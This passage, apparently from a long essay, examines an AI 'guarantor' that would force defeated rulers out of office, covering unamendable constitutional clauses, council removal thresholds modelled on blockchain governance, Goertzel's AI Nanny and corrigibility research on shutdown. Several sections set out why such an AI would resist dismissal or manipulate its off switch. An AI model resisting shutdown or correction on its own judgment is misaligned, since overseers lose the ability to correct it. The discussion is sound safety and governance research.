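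The clause itself also has to be unamendable. Portugal's 1976 constitution contained a list of unamendable principles, including collective ownership of the means of production. In 1989 the Portuguese amended the list and dropped that principle. Nobody asked the constitutional court to review the change. Roznai considers such manoeuvres a fraud on the constitution and thinks judges should treat every unamendable clause as covering itself, but he advises drafters to write this into the clause.

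Roznai cites the French jurist Georges Vedel's remark that no one can give an unamendable clause to a jailer who will keep it intact. A guarantor would be such a jailer. Roznai also discusses Hans Kelsen's view that a rule may validly forbid its own repeal but stops being valid once it stops being effective. The guarantor could keep the rule effective by force.

A guarantor that followed Roznai would obey the people but not a parliament acting beyond its delegated power, so it would have to tell the two apart. A president could hold a hurried plebiscite and call the result the will of the people. If the mandate sets a procedure for the people to act, the guarantor can check whether they followed it, but whoever wrote the procedure has limited what the people can do. Without a procedure, the guarantor must judge whether a convention or a general strike expresses the people's will. Setting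 a procedure is less dangerous. It is also less at odds with the idea of constituent power than it may seem, since Roznai observes that countries such as South Africa have made new constitutions under rules agreed beforehand. Article 146 of Germany's Basic Law provides that the Basic Law lapses when a constitution freely adopted by the German people takes effect.

### Honduras and El Salvador

Honduras and El Salvador both made a ban on presidential re-election unamendable, and both governments got around it through court rulings. Such a ban differs from the guarantee because it forces out a president whom voters may want to keep.

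To keep presidents from staying too long, the Honduran constitution of 1982 limited them to a single four-year term. Article 374 ruled out any amendment of the limit, and Article 239 removed from office anyone who tried to change it (Landau 2015, *Honduras*). In 2009 President Manuel Zelaya pressed ahead, against court orders, with a vote on whether to call an assembly to write a new constitution. Soldiers put him on a plane to Costa Rica before his term had ended. Congress then used Article 239 as an excuse for the coup. It declared that Zelaya had broken the article, although he had never admitted wanting to change the term limit and Congress had no clear power to remove him.

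In 2012 Congress replaced four of the five judges in the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber, again without clear authority, after they had blocked a law on the police. On 22 April 2015 the chamber set aside the ban on re-election and the provisions that protected it. Fifteen legislators and a former president, nearly all from the ruling party, had brought the case. Many of the politicians who had used Article 239 to justify removing Zelaya now wanted it gone. The judges reasoned partly that the ban violated voters' freedom of choice, and they hinted at the doctrine that courts may strike down amendments that destroy a constitution's basic principles. Landau objects that the ban was part of the original constitution and one of its central principles.

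President Juan Orlando Hernández won a second term in 2017 after a disputed count. Four years later his party lost the presidency to Xiomara Castro, Zelaya's wife, and handed over power. Hondurans could still vote out a government even though they had lost their term limit.

*From Term Limits to No Limits* (Olmedo, 2025) lists six provisions against consecutive re-election that El Salvador's constitution contained. Under one of them, violating the principle that presidents must alternate "compels insurrection". The last safeguard was therefore bloodshed, which Popper wanted to make unnecessary.

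On 1 May 2021 El Salvador's Legislative Assembly, in which President Nayib Bukele's party had won two-thirds of the seats, dismissed all the judges of the constitutional chamber and appointed new ones the same day. Four months later, the new judges ruled that a sitting president could run again. Bukele did so in 2024 and won about 85 per cent of the vote. From January 2025 a single legislature could amend the constitution. Previously, two successive legislatures had to approve any amendment, which gave voters a chance to elect different people in between.

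On 31 July 2025 the Assembly voted 57 to 3 to allow unlimited re-election, lengthen the presidential term to six years and abolish the second round of presidential elections. According to Human Rights Watch's *El Salvador's Democracy Is Dying* (2025), the Assembly approved the changes at eight in the evening and ratified them two hours later. Olmedo points out that the constitution still contained the clause forbidding changes to the rules on re-election. Bukele's opponents had no independent court to apply that clause. 14ymedio's *El Tribunal Supremo oficializa la candidatura de Bukele* (2026) reports that the electoral tribunal has made his candidacy for a third term official.

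The dismissal of the Salvadoran judges would have satisfied a crude version of the constructive vote. The chamber was never empty, and its written powers did not change. But the Assembly ended the chamber's protection by skipping the prescribed selection procedure and picking judges who would read the constitution differently. So requiring a successor with the same mandate is not enough to preserve a guarantee. The rulers must also be unable to choose the successor or its certifiers, and a parliamentary majority must be unable to replace all the certifiers at once.

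A guarantor would not necessarily have changed the outcome. If its mandate had covered only rulers who lose a vote, it would have had no reason to act in 2024, since Bukele won. If it had enforced the ban but let the constitutional chamber interpret it, it would have followed the new judges. To keep him off the ballot, it would have had to put its own reading above that of the country's highest court, against the wishes of most voters.

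### Whether a people may end the guarantee for good

Popper called the possibility that a majority might choose a tyrant the paradox of democracy. *Popper's Paradox of Democracy* (2012) traces the phrase to a footnote in *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, where it appears alongside the better-known paradox of tolerance. If democracy is just majority rule, a democrat has to accept the tyrant because the majority chose him, and oppose him because he will end majority rule. Popper removed the contradiction by basing democracy on the avoidance of tyranny, but he conceded in the same book that no method of avoiding tyranny is foolproof.

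Karl Loewenstein, a German scholar who had emigrated to the United States, advocated militant democracy in the 1930s. As Simon recounts, he saw fascism less as an ideology than as a technique for gaining power by exploiting democratic rights. He argued that democracies should stop extending those rights to people who meant to destroy them. His followers' methods included emergency powers, a stronger executive, and restrictions on speech and assembly, all of which a ruler can turn against ordinary opponents.

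A guarantor could defend democracy without banning a party or silencing anyone. Voters could elect a would-be dictator, and he could argue openly for abolishing elections, but he would have to leave if he lost the next one. Hart's distinction between two kinds of unlimited power, which Suber uses to analyse Ross's puzzle, helps to describe this arrangement. Someone with continuing power can decide anything at any time except to give that power up for good, while someone with self-embracing power can do that too. A permanent guarantee would give the people continuing power over their rulers. John Stuart Mill similarly denied that an individual's freedom includes permission to give it away.

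Majoritarians reply that this uses force to settle a question that people should settle for themselves. *Democratic revisability and the legitimacy of constitutional entrenchments* describes their view that only majorities should decide what the law is, because people disagree deeply about values. Defenders of entrenchment point out that constitutions usually come from a broader process than ordinary laws do. But a broad vote held a century ago doesn't let people alive today change the result.

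El Salvador's government uses the majoritarian argument in practice. According to la diaria's *Nayib Bukele fue ratificado como candidato a un tercer mandato* (2026), it presents the reforms as a response to the popular will, and Bukele has complained that most developed countries let a head of government run indefinitely without anyone objecting. He has a point, since Germany sets no limit on how long a chancellor may serve and still passes Popper's test. The question is whether Salvadorans could still dismiss him if they changed their minds. Polls put his approval at about 90 per cent, but high approval is weaker evidence of consent where people are afraid to disapprove, and Olmedo cites a survey in which 57.9 per cent of respondents thought that criticising the president or the government was likely to have bad consequences for them.

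Even so, Bukele would probably have won a fair vote on re-election, which is awkward for both sides. Militant democrats can say that the guarantee has to be permanent because a popular enough ruler will meet almost any requirement for changing it, while majoritarians can say that overruling a people is hardest to justify when nearly all of them agree.

Kelsen, writing in 1932, sided with the majoritarians. He thought democrats must not defend democracy by dictatorial means, and should stay loyal to their flag even as the ship went down, hoping that the ideal of freedom would one day return. Simon also cites Invernizzi and Zuckerman, who argued more recently that collective self-government involves accepting some political risk.

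El Salvador once fulfilled Kelsen's hope. Its 1886 constitution made the ban on consecutive re-election unamendable. In 1939 the dictator Maximiliano Hernández Martínez introduced a new constitution that let him stay in office "on this one occasion only", and he arranged another exception in 1944. A general strike forced him out that year, and the country restored the 1886 constitution. Germany also recovered its democracy, but only after a world war. Both dictators needed workers and soldiers. A ruler with an obedient machine army could outlast a strike, so a people that abolished the guarantee might never be able to restore it.

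This weakens the majoritarian case for letting a single vote decide. A majority that abolishes the guarantee while such an army exists may be deciding for every later majority as well, which majoritarians have no reason to allow. The same objection applies to founders who make the guarantee permanent, because they also decide for everyone after them. Only a guarantee that is in force, and that the people can end, leaves the choice open to the next generation. That is a reason to let the people abolish it, but also to make abolition much harder than replacement, since they can follow a mistaken replacement with another but may be unable to reverse a mistaken abolition.

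## Setting the votes, delays and expiry dates for removal

To make abolition harder than replacement, a constitution has to set how many council members must agree, how long they must wait, and when the guarantor's authority expires if nobody renews it. A ruler can bribe a handful of members to dismiss a sound guarantor if only a few votes are needed, or to keep one that secretly obeys her if nearly all are needed. Blockchain developers face a similar choice when they decide who may overrule an automatic system that guards other people's money.

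### Buterin's model

In *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, asked when a small council should be able to overrule a rollup's proof system. A rollup processes transactions outside Ethereum and reports the results back to it, and the proof system is the code that checks those reports. A bug in the code could let an attacker take all the users' money, but so could a corrupt council.

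He compared three rules for overriding the code. Under the first, any four of seven members can overrule it, which makes the code merely advisory. Under the second, six of eight must agree. The third allows no override. He assumed that each member has a 10 per cent chance of failing, independently of the others, and that a failed member both approves wrong decisions and refuses to approve right ones.

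Buterin does not discuss AI that guarantees elections, so applying his formulas to a guarantor goes beyond his article. Let *q* be the probability that the guarantor fails during one presidential term, for instance by leaving a loser in office or expelling a winner.

| Rule | The public loses its protection when | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 4-of-7 | At least four members fail | 0.27% |
| 6-of-8 | The guarantor and at least three members fail, or at least six members fail | 3.81% × *q* + 0.002% |
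| No override | The guarantor fails | *q* |

The 3.81 per cent is the probability that at least three of the eight members fail, leaving at most five to cast the six votes needed to overrule a faulty guarantor. It is the sum of C(8, *i*) × 0.1^*i* × 0.9^(8−*i*) for *i* from 3 to 8. The 0.002 per cent is the probability that at least six members fail, which is enough to overrule a guarantor that is working properly.

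If *q* is 1 per cent, the 6-of-8 rule fails about 0.04 per cent of the time, and it is the best of Buterin's three rules for any *q* between about 0.002 and 7.1 per cent. If *q* is lower, the guarantor is safer left alone, because the council would be more likely to do harm than good. If *q* is higher, the guarantor should only advise the council. A 5-of-8 rule, which is not one of Buterin's three, beats 6-of-8 once *q* is above about 1.2 per cent, because blocking a justified override then takes four failed members rather than three.

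The model assumes that an override works. On a rollup, code carries out the council's vote, but an AI might not comply. If a faulty guarantor ignored half of all valid votes, the failure rate of the 6-of-8 rule at *q* = 1 per cent would rise from 0.04 to about 0.5 per cent.

### Members who fail often, or all together

A 10 per cent failure rate may be too optimistic for members whom a president can threaten. If each member fails 30 per cent of the time, the 6-of-8 rule's probability of failure is about 45% × *q* + 1.1%. Having no override is then best if *q* is below about 2 per cent, and the 4-of-7 rule is best only if *q* is above about 26 per cent.

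It is even riskier to assume that members fail independently. Buterin concedes that they could collude, or that somebody could coerce or hack them all in the same way, and he takes this as a reason to limit the council's power. A president might, for example, put all eight members under the protection of her own police. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance per term that a ruler captures the whole council, in addition to the original 10 per cent for each member. With *q* at 1 per cent, the rules compare as follows:

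| Assumption about the council | 4-of-7 | 6-of-8 | No override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each member fails 10% of the time | 0.27% | 0.04% | 1% |
| Each member fails 30% of the time | 12.6% | 1.6% | 1% |
| 10%, plus a 2% chance of capturing everyone | 2.3% | 2.0% | 1% |

In the last case, 6-of-8 does worse than no override, and requiring all eight votes would not help, because the ruler has all eight. At this value of *q*, the override reduces the risk only if the chance of capturing everyone is below about 1 per cent. Nobody knows either probability for a system that does not exist, so designers cannot use the model to choose the rule. It does show that the exact threshold matters less than whether one person can capture every member.

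Buterin also describes a way to make a captured council less dangerous. A rollup can run two proof systems and let the council act only to choose between their answers when they disagree. Two guarantors could be set up the same way. If each gives a wrong verdict 1 per cent of the time, independently, they disagree in about 2 per cent of cases and are both wrong in one case in 10,000. With a 4-of-7 council that only settles disagreements, the total failure rate would be about 0.055 per cent, even with the 2 per cent chance of capture.

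However, a ruler who had captured the council could cause a disagreement by tampering with one guarantor. The guarantors might also share a flaw, as the watcher AIs might, and so agree on a wrong verdict. The council would then have no power to act, because it can act only when the guarantors disagree.

### Failures that nobody can correct

These figures cover a single term, so they make an unremovable guarantor look better than it is, because once it fails, it stays failed. If the chance of failure is 1 per cent per term, the chance that it has failed at some point reaches 63 per cent over 100 terms (1 − 0.99^100), and the country would spend an average of about 37 of those terms under a failed guarantor. If instead a ruler captures the council in 2 per cent of terms, and the country recovers by the next term each time, the country loses only about two terms in 100.

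Recovery is doubtful because a ruler might use the captured council to abolish the guarantee and then stay in office with the backing of an obedient machine army. If the chance of this is 2 per cent per term, the chance that it happens at least once in 100 terms is about 87 per cent. A removable guarantor is therefore safer in the long run only if a ruler who captures the council cannot use it to do something irreversible.

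Users of a blockchain system that nobody can override can protect themselves by taking their money out. In 2026 the rollup Aztec gave up the power to change its own code but, according to the news site The Defiant, kept an escape hatch through which users can always leave. Citizens could escape a faulty guarantor only by emigrating.

### Separate rules for pausing, replacing and abolishing

A country can make capture less damaging by letting the council pause and replace the guarantor but not abolish the guarantee. These decisions need different votes and delays because they differ in how urgent they are and in how much harm a mistake would do.

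A pause has to be quick. Buterin says the main objection he hears to high thresholds is that six of eight members may not sign in time to deal with a critical bug. He would let any single member delay withdrawals for one or two weeks while the others decide. A single member could likewise pause the guarantor and hand its work to the caretaker. If eight members each fail 10 per cent of the time, there is a 57 per cent chance that at least one fails, so a pause must do little harm even if a member misuses it.

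Pauses also have to expire automatically. If ending a pause took a council vote, whoever started it could bribe a few members to block the vote. L2BEAT's *Stages update*, a set of rules from an organisation that rates rollups, lets people outside the council order emergency pauses only if the pauses expire and a cooldown follows. For a guarantor, the cooldown should apply to the whole council, since eight members taking turns could otherwise keep it paused for 16 weeks. A majority should still be able to pause it during the cooldown, because otherwise a corrupt member could use up the only available pause before it was needed.

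Replacement needs more votes, but a very high threshold helps anyone who wants to keep a corrupt guarantor. L2BEAT describes a similar weakness in the rollup OP Mainnet. The foundation behind it could have switched to a mode in which only the foundation reported results, submitted a false result, and taken the money seven days later. Stopping this took ten of 13 council members, so the foundation could have prevented it by bribing four. If the rule had required all 13, one bribe would have been enough. Under a 6-of-8 rule, a ruler needs six members to replace a sound guarantor but only three to keep a corrupt one. Under a 5-of-8 rule, she needs five to replace a sound one and four to keep a corrupt one. The 5-of-8 rule suits replacement better because the country can correct a mistake by replacing the guarantor again.

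Delays serve a different purpose for citizens than for investors. Under L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* (2025), the middle rating requires seven days' notice of changes that come from outside the council, and the top rating requires 30 days' notice of unwanted changes, so that users can leave first. Citizens who cannot leave benefit from a delay only if they can use it to stop the decision, in court or at an election. A country might choose figures such as these:

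| Decision | Votes | Delay | If it is a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | One council member | None | The pause ends after 14 days |
| Replace | Five of eight council members | 7 days | The council can replace the new guarantor |
| Abolish | Two referendums, with a general election between them | At least a year | People may be unable to reverse it |

A pause has to last at least as long as replacement takes. If replacement took 30 days and a pause lasted 14, a faulty guarantor would be back in control for 16 days before its dismissal took effect.

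Votes for removal should expire too. In April 2026 thieves took about $285 million from Drift, a trading platform whose five-member council could act on two signatures. Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), a law firm's account, describes how they posed as a trading firm, met Drift's staff at conferences over several months and deposited more than $1 million of their own. They then tricked two council members into signing a transfer of administrative control in advance. Transactions on Drift's blockchain, Solana, normally lapse after about 90 seconds, but the thieves used a feature that keeps a transaction valid indefinitely. Nothing delayed the transfer once they submitted it, and they emptied the accounts within minutes.

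Buterin calculates that failed members can act wrongly 8.1 per cent of the time if two of five votes are enough, and 0.9 per cent of the time if three are needed. Crowell & Moring recommend majority thresholds and a wait of 24 to 72 hours before major decisions take effect. Unless each signature for the guarantor's dismissal expired after a few days, a president could collect signatures one at a time over years and hold them until the week before an election.

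Three weeks after the Drift theft, the council of another rollup, Arbitrum, combined a fast freeze with a slow final decision. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains that the council froze more than 30,000 ether, Ethereum's currency, in a thief's account and left its release to a later governance vote. To do this, the council temporarily rewrote part of the system so that it could move the money as if it were the thief. People on Arbitrum's forum praised the result but asked what would prevent the council from doing the same in a less clear case. A guarantor's pause switch should only be able to pause it, because a council that could rewrite the guarantor in an emergency could make it obey a ruler.

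### A council that stops functioning

Council members die, resign and lose their keys, and a president who appoints their successors can leave the seats empty. Under a 6-of-8 rule, three vacancies leave too few members to pass any vote. The president could therefore block the council without capturing it, much as Telavi avoided a vote by not convening Tuvalu's Parliament.

In late 2025, L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* proposed a "walkaway test" for this danger. A rollup's protections would have to hold even if its council became permanently inactive, except when there were bugs. L2BEAT objected to projects that relied on their councils for everyday safety. On Starknet, for example, any three of the 12 council members could take over if the rollup's operator broke down or refused to process someone's transactions. In theory, this protection failed only if ten members refused to act,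 but L2BEAT doubted that members could set up the necessary equipment in time, and nobody had specified how a blocked user would contact them.

Starknet's *Feedback and Counterproposal on L2Beat's Stage 1 Requirements Proposed Update* places such a test at a higher maturity level. Buterin has used the same phrase more broadly, for a network that would stay usable without constant updates. The Defiant's *Buterin Calls for Ethereum Updates to Ensure Blockchain Outlasts Its Developers* quotes his comparison with a hammer, which still belongs to its buyer if the seller disappears.

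A rollup passes the test if it runs well without its council, but a guarantor that kept running without its council could no longer be dismissed. If the guarantor needed the council's regular approval to keep running, it would shut down when the council became inactive, and the guarantee would lapse. To avoid both outcomes, the power of removal has to pass to somebody else when the council stops acting. For instance, if the council missed two scheduled roll-calls, a petition from 5 per cent of voters could trigger a national vote on replacing the guarantor. L2BEAT recommends a similar remedy for Starknet, in which anyone may take over the operator's work if the operator fails. Filling vacancies by lot from a standing list would also stop the president from making the council inactive.

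### Voting rules that survive a vote on themselves

A well-chosen threshold offers no protection if a parliament can easily change it. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barberà and Jackson (2004) treat a constitution as a pair of voting rules, one for ordinary decisions and one, possibly different, for changing the constitution. They call a constitution self-stable if a society voting under its rules would not change it.

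In a hypothetical assembly of 100 members, the number of votes needed to replace the guarantor is also the number needed to change that threshold. Thirty-five members want the threshold to be 51 votes, 30 want 60, and 35 want 75, and each member prefers a number closer to their own choice.

- At 51, a proposal to move to 60 gets 65 votes and passes, so 51 is not self-stable.
- At 60, a proposal to lower the threshold gets 35 votes, and so does a proposal to raise it. Both fail.
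- At 75, a proposal to move to 60 gets 65 votes, ten too few. The threshold stays at 75 although most members dislike it.

High thresholds thus tend to stay in place, whether or not they are good. Low thresholds tend to be easy to change. If one council member can pause the guarantor, and one member can also change the rule on pauses, any dissatisfied member can rewrite that rule. Barberà and Jackson prove that some societies have no self-stable constitution that uses the same voting rule for ordinary decisions and for changing that rule, but that every society has one if the two rules may differ.

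People's preferences about voting rules depend on the decisions they expect from them, so a stable rule can become unstable after an election. A president's supporters will want it to be easy to dismiss the guarantor if they expect it to remove her. If the group that wants a threshold of 51 votes grew from 35 members to 65, it could lower the threshold from 60. The threshold for changing the rules should therefore be higher than any majority a ruler is likely to win, but El Salvador's Assembly abolished its limits on re-election with 95 per cent of the votes. Against a majority of that size, a waiting period that includes an election offers more protection than a higher threshold.

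### Goertzel's AI Nanny

An expiry date can end a guarantor's authority without a vote. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) proposed such a temporary ruler. His AI Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than humans and would control worldwide surveillance and a huge number of robots. It would hold off dangerous technologies while people worked out how to safely create a far more intelligent AI. One of its goals would be to cede control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number Goertzel calls somewhat arbitrary. It would also be strongly inhibited from changing its goals.

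The Nanny would also have a mandate to prevent technologies that threatened its ability to carry out its other goals. Those could include any device able to switch it off, and perhaps the more intelligent successor. By the time the handover came due, the Nanny might have suppressed everything that could force it to comply. Even if it handed over control on time, control would go to another AI, so people would still not have a ruler they could dismiss.

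Under Goertzel's safeguards, the Nanny would avoid actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of them beforehand, and it would listen to suggestions that it had misunderstood its goals. He admits that it might misunderstand this instruction too. He answers "Oops" to the question of what would happen if somebody found a fatal flaw shortly after the launch. With a 1 per cent chance of failure in each four-year term, the chance of at least one failure in 200 years is about 40 per cent.

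The end date is also not firm. Goertzel suggests that if nobody had solved the problem after 200 years, people might launch the Nanny for another couple of centuries. In a later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, he also considers a version that would hold off the more intelligent AI "eternally". LessWrong's *Nanny AI* cites an objection by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that making a Nanny safe would require solving most of the problems of making the more intelligent AI safe. If they are right, there is much less reason to build the Nanny first.

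Earlier expiry would be safer. If a guarantor with a 1 per cent chance of failing per term is replaced by a sound one every five terms, the country spends about three terms in 100 under a failed guarantor, compared with 37 if it is never replaced. This assumes that the old guarantor obeys its expiry date and that the new one doesn't inherit its faults.

### How a ruler can use an expiry date

With periodic reauthorisation, the guarantor's authority ends unless somebody renews it, so it matters a great deal who can do so. In the United States, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Democracy's *Rebalancing National Security* calls this safeguard and two that rely on Congress "impotent". Presidents have little reason to let their own powers lapse. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman (2004) has proposed a stricter system for emergency powers, a "super-majoritarian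 escalator" in which each extension needs a larger majority than the one before.

An escalator, which raises the share of votes needed for each renewal, is useful against a ruler who wants the guarantor renewed, but it also makes it easier for a ruler who fears the guarantor to let it expire. If the fifth renewal needed 80 per cent of legislators, her party could block it with 21 per cent.

Guatemala's president ended an investigation of his own campaign by letting the investigators' mandate expire, which did not require him to prove a fault or win a vote. The UN-backed International Commission against Impunity in Guatemala was investigating alleged illegal campaign funding and helping to prosecute his son and brother. Human Rights Watch's *Guatemala* (2018) describes how President Jimmy Morales, flanked by dozens of senior military officers, announced on 31 August 2018 that he would not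 request an extension. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Takes note of Decision Not to Extend Agreement* confirmed that the mandate would end on 3 September 2019. The commission closed that month, and International Crisis Group (2019) noted that courts had by then acquitted the son and brother. Morales was still not a suitable judge of whether the commission should continue, though the acquittals may lend some support to complaints about it.

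A president could treat a guarantor the same way. Suppose its authorisation ends on 31 December, the election is in November and her term ends on 20 January. She loses, and her party blocks the renewal in parliament without breaking any rule. When she refuses to leave on 20 January, the country has had no guarantor for 19 days. Even before the election, she could demand concessions for renewal, such as immunity from prosecution.

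Moving the expiry date to the middle of her term would help, unless she could call an early election or postpone a regular one. A more reliable rule is that the caretaker takes over whenever a renewal fails, so the post is never vacant and parliament can argue only about which guarantor comes next. Authorisation could also continue automatically until a disputed transfer of power is complete. A court, not the guarantor, should then declare the transfer complete, since the guarantor could otherwise extend its own authorisation by prolonging the dispute. After, say, 90 days, the caretaker would take over even if the dispute continued.

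The guarantee itself could come up for a vote every 25 years, so that each generation has a chance to reject it. Ending it should still take two referendums with a general election between them. If nobody organises the 25-year vote, the guarantee should remain in force.

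## Making the AI accept its own dismissal

Votes, delays and expiry dates work only if the guarantor stops when the rules require it to. An AI that can overcome a president's army could probably ignore eight council members, so its designers have to make it accept a dismissal that it could resist. Most research on this problem concerns an AI with a single operator, but a guarantor would serve a whole society, in which a ruler may be trying to take control of the off switch.

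### What a corrigible AI has to do

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term in its title. The paper describes a corrigible AI as one that tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps. It does not deceive or manipulate them. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, the AI repairs it or at least reports the fault. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds other systems.

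To accept its own dismissal, an AI guarantor must do more than obey the order. Even an obedient guarantor would fail if it talked the remover out of ever giving the order, or if it programmed army robots that kept working after it was dismissed.

For the narrower problem of a shutdown button, Soares and his co-authors set five conditions:

1. The AI shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to stop anyone from pressing it.
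3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It builds other systems only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal in full.

An AI that wanted to be shut down but could not reach its shutdown button might do damage on purpose so that its programmers would press it.

### Why a guarantor would tend to resist

If the guarantor's only goal is that defeated rulers leave office, it has a reason to resist dismissal once it works out that they are more likely to leave while it is running, even if it has no fear of death. Changes to its goal raise the same difficulty, because it would judge a new goal by its current one. If its makers had mistakenly trained it to keep out every candidate who criticised the courts, it might understand that they had meant something else and still have a reason to stop them from correcting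 the mistake.

Researchers dispute how far this reasoning applies to AI in general. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an AI may have several goals, and that respect for people's wishes could outweigh the advantages of staying switched on. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects to a related argument on the grounds that knowing what most possible goals would lead an AI to do tells us little about what a particular AI will do. These objections are less reassuring about a guarantor, because its designers would deliberately give it a goal that it could better achieve by surviving. Thorstad's point does suggest a remedy. Designers could give the guarantor a second goal of accepting dismissal, strong enough to outweigh the advantages of staying switched on.

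It is hard to set the right reward for accepting shutdown. Suppose the guarantor expects to score 8 points by staying in office and gets a fixed score for shutting down when told to. If that score is 5, it gains by keeping people away from the shutdown button, and if it is 12, it gains by provoking them to press it. Only a score equal to what the guarantor expects from staying in office removes both incentives, and that expectation changes as new opinion polls come out.

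Soares and colleagues therefore examined utility indifference, a technique that keeps adjusting the shutdown score so that the AI always expects to do equally well whether or not the shutdown button is pressed. Such an AI would have no incentive to influence the button, but the researchers found two faults that would be serious in a guarantor.

Since the AI expects full compensation for being shut down, it will not make even a tiny sacrifice to ensure that the machines it builds obey a shutdown command. A guarantor writing software for a fleet of drones would leave out the shutdown code if that saved a minute.

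The other fault is that the AI plans as if nobody will ever press the button, so it ignores every outcome in which someone does. In the paper's example, an AI gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 points on average. But if the AI builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, it counts only heads and values the plan at 10. A guarantor with this fault might arrange its own dismissal whenever a defeated president refused to leave, because it would then count only the peaceful handovers and rate its plan a complete success.

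Penalties for deception do not solve the problem either, because an AI that still wants to deceive will look for methods that the penalty's wording doesn't cover. Soares and his co-authors wanted an AI that never starts looking for such methods, and concluded in 2015 that nobody knew how to build one. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes ranking the AI's goals so that deference always comes before the task, and proves that this design meets conditions like those Soares and his co-authors set. The proof assumes that the humans in charge are reasonably vigilant, but a ruler who had captured the remover would make sure they weren't.

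### Thornley's three theorems

These results treat the AI as a machine that maximises a score. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved similar results for a wider class of agents. His agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to cause someone to press it.

Under the First Theorem, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent it from being pressed, and an agent that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed. The theorem applies only if the agent has consistent preferences, thinks at least one step ahead, and has no objection to button tampering as such.

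According to the Second Theorem, a useful agent can rarely avoid such a preference. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts, in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer. If it is indifferent between a short run and a long run with three facts each, it must prefer a long run with four to the short run with three. It can lack a preference in at most six of the 36 possible pairs of a short and a long run, so in at least 30 it has a reason to interfere with the button.

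The Third Theorem shows that a patient agent, meaning one willing to give up something now for a larger gain later, will in some cases also give up something now to control the button later. The more patient the agent is, the more it will sacrifice. This is a problem for a guarantor, which has to be patient enough to prepare for an election four years away.

A safe agent has to violate at least one of the theorems' conditions. Designers could train it to dislike tampering, but Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident the dislike was general and strong enough. He has also worked on agents that have no preference between runs of different lengths. Thorstad describes how Cullen and colleagues trained small agents of this kind in grid games. One simple game lasts two moves unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button to reach both coins on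 the board. A neutral agent picks one of the two lengths at random and collects what it can in that time.

A neutral guarantor would not use any resources to prolong its own term, but it also would not act if its power supply was failing two days before a handover. Thorstad calls such losses a safety tax, and shows that the tax can grow without limit as the rewards of a longer run increase. A country could probably accept this tax for a guarantor, as long as engineers were responsible for keeping the system running and a caretaker stood ready.

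Thorstad also denies that the theorems show much about danger, because nobody in Thornley's model has asked the agent to stop. His dog wants to eat something disgusting off the pavement, but would rather drop it once told to. He argues that a request to shut down is likewise evidence that carrying on would do harm, so an AI that cares what people want will prefer to comply. This is plausible for a household robot, but a guarantor might take the request as evidence that the president has captured the remover, and its concern for what people want would then give it a reason to resist.

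### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) had already expressed mathematically the idea that a request carries information. In its model, a robot has the same goals as its human but is unsure whether a planned action would be good for her. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide. If she always decides correctly, proposing is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better when the action could turn out good or bad.

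*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A robot considers booking Alice an expensive hotel. The hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the robot asks first, Alice accepts in 60 per cent of cases, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18 on average.

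The advantage of asking shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If the hotel's value lies between −10 and 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. If the robot misread the answer 2% of the time, asking would be worth about 39.7, and the robot would book without asking. Neth argues that, because signals can mislead, the game does not guarantee deference. He adds that some sensible AIs might not value the information at all, for example if they gave extra weight to the worst case or were unsure that they would update their beliefs correctly.

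The human's competence matters too. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to show an unaccompanied toddler a big red off switch. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, worked out the exact limit for a robot whose estimate of an action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The robot defers if

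|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

where β measures how erratically the human decides. At a β near 0 she nearly always makes the better choice, while at a very high β she might as well toss a coin. If the robot's uncertainty σ is halved, it will put up with only a quarter as much human error. A guarantor that grew surer of itself with every election it handled would thus become less willing to defer, unless its removers improved just as quickly.

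*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that an AI that knows more than the person it helps sometimes does best for both of them by avoiding shutdown, even if that person is perfectly rational. Letting the two exchange a limited number of messages can make the AI defer less. A citizens' assembly would know far less than a guarantor about most disputes, so briefing its members better would not necessarily make the guarantor defer to them more.

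Agrawal and his co-authors also show that AIs that defer individually may stop deferring as a group. Deference carries over if the effect of two AIs acting together is the sum of their separate effects, but it can fail otherwise. The guarantor, its caretaker and its watchers would constantly affect one another's work, so designers would have to consider them together.

### When a ruler may control the switch

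In all these games, the human who can switch off the AI makes honest mistakes at worst. An AI that guarantees that rulers can be removed also has to allow for the possibility that a president controls whoever can remove the AI.

Suppose the guarantor believes that a president has lost an election, and it is about to cut her off from the army's machines. Intervening is worth +10 if the guarantor is right and −20 if it is wrong, because it would then have disarmed the lawful winner. Doing nothing is worth 0. A sound remover stops only wrong interventions, while a captured one stops them all. Let *c* be the probability that the remover is captured.

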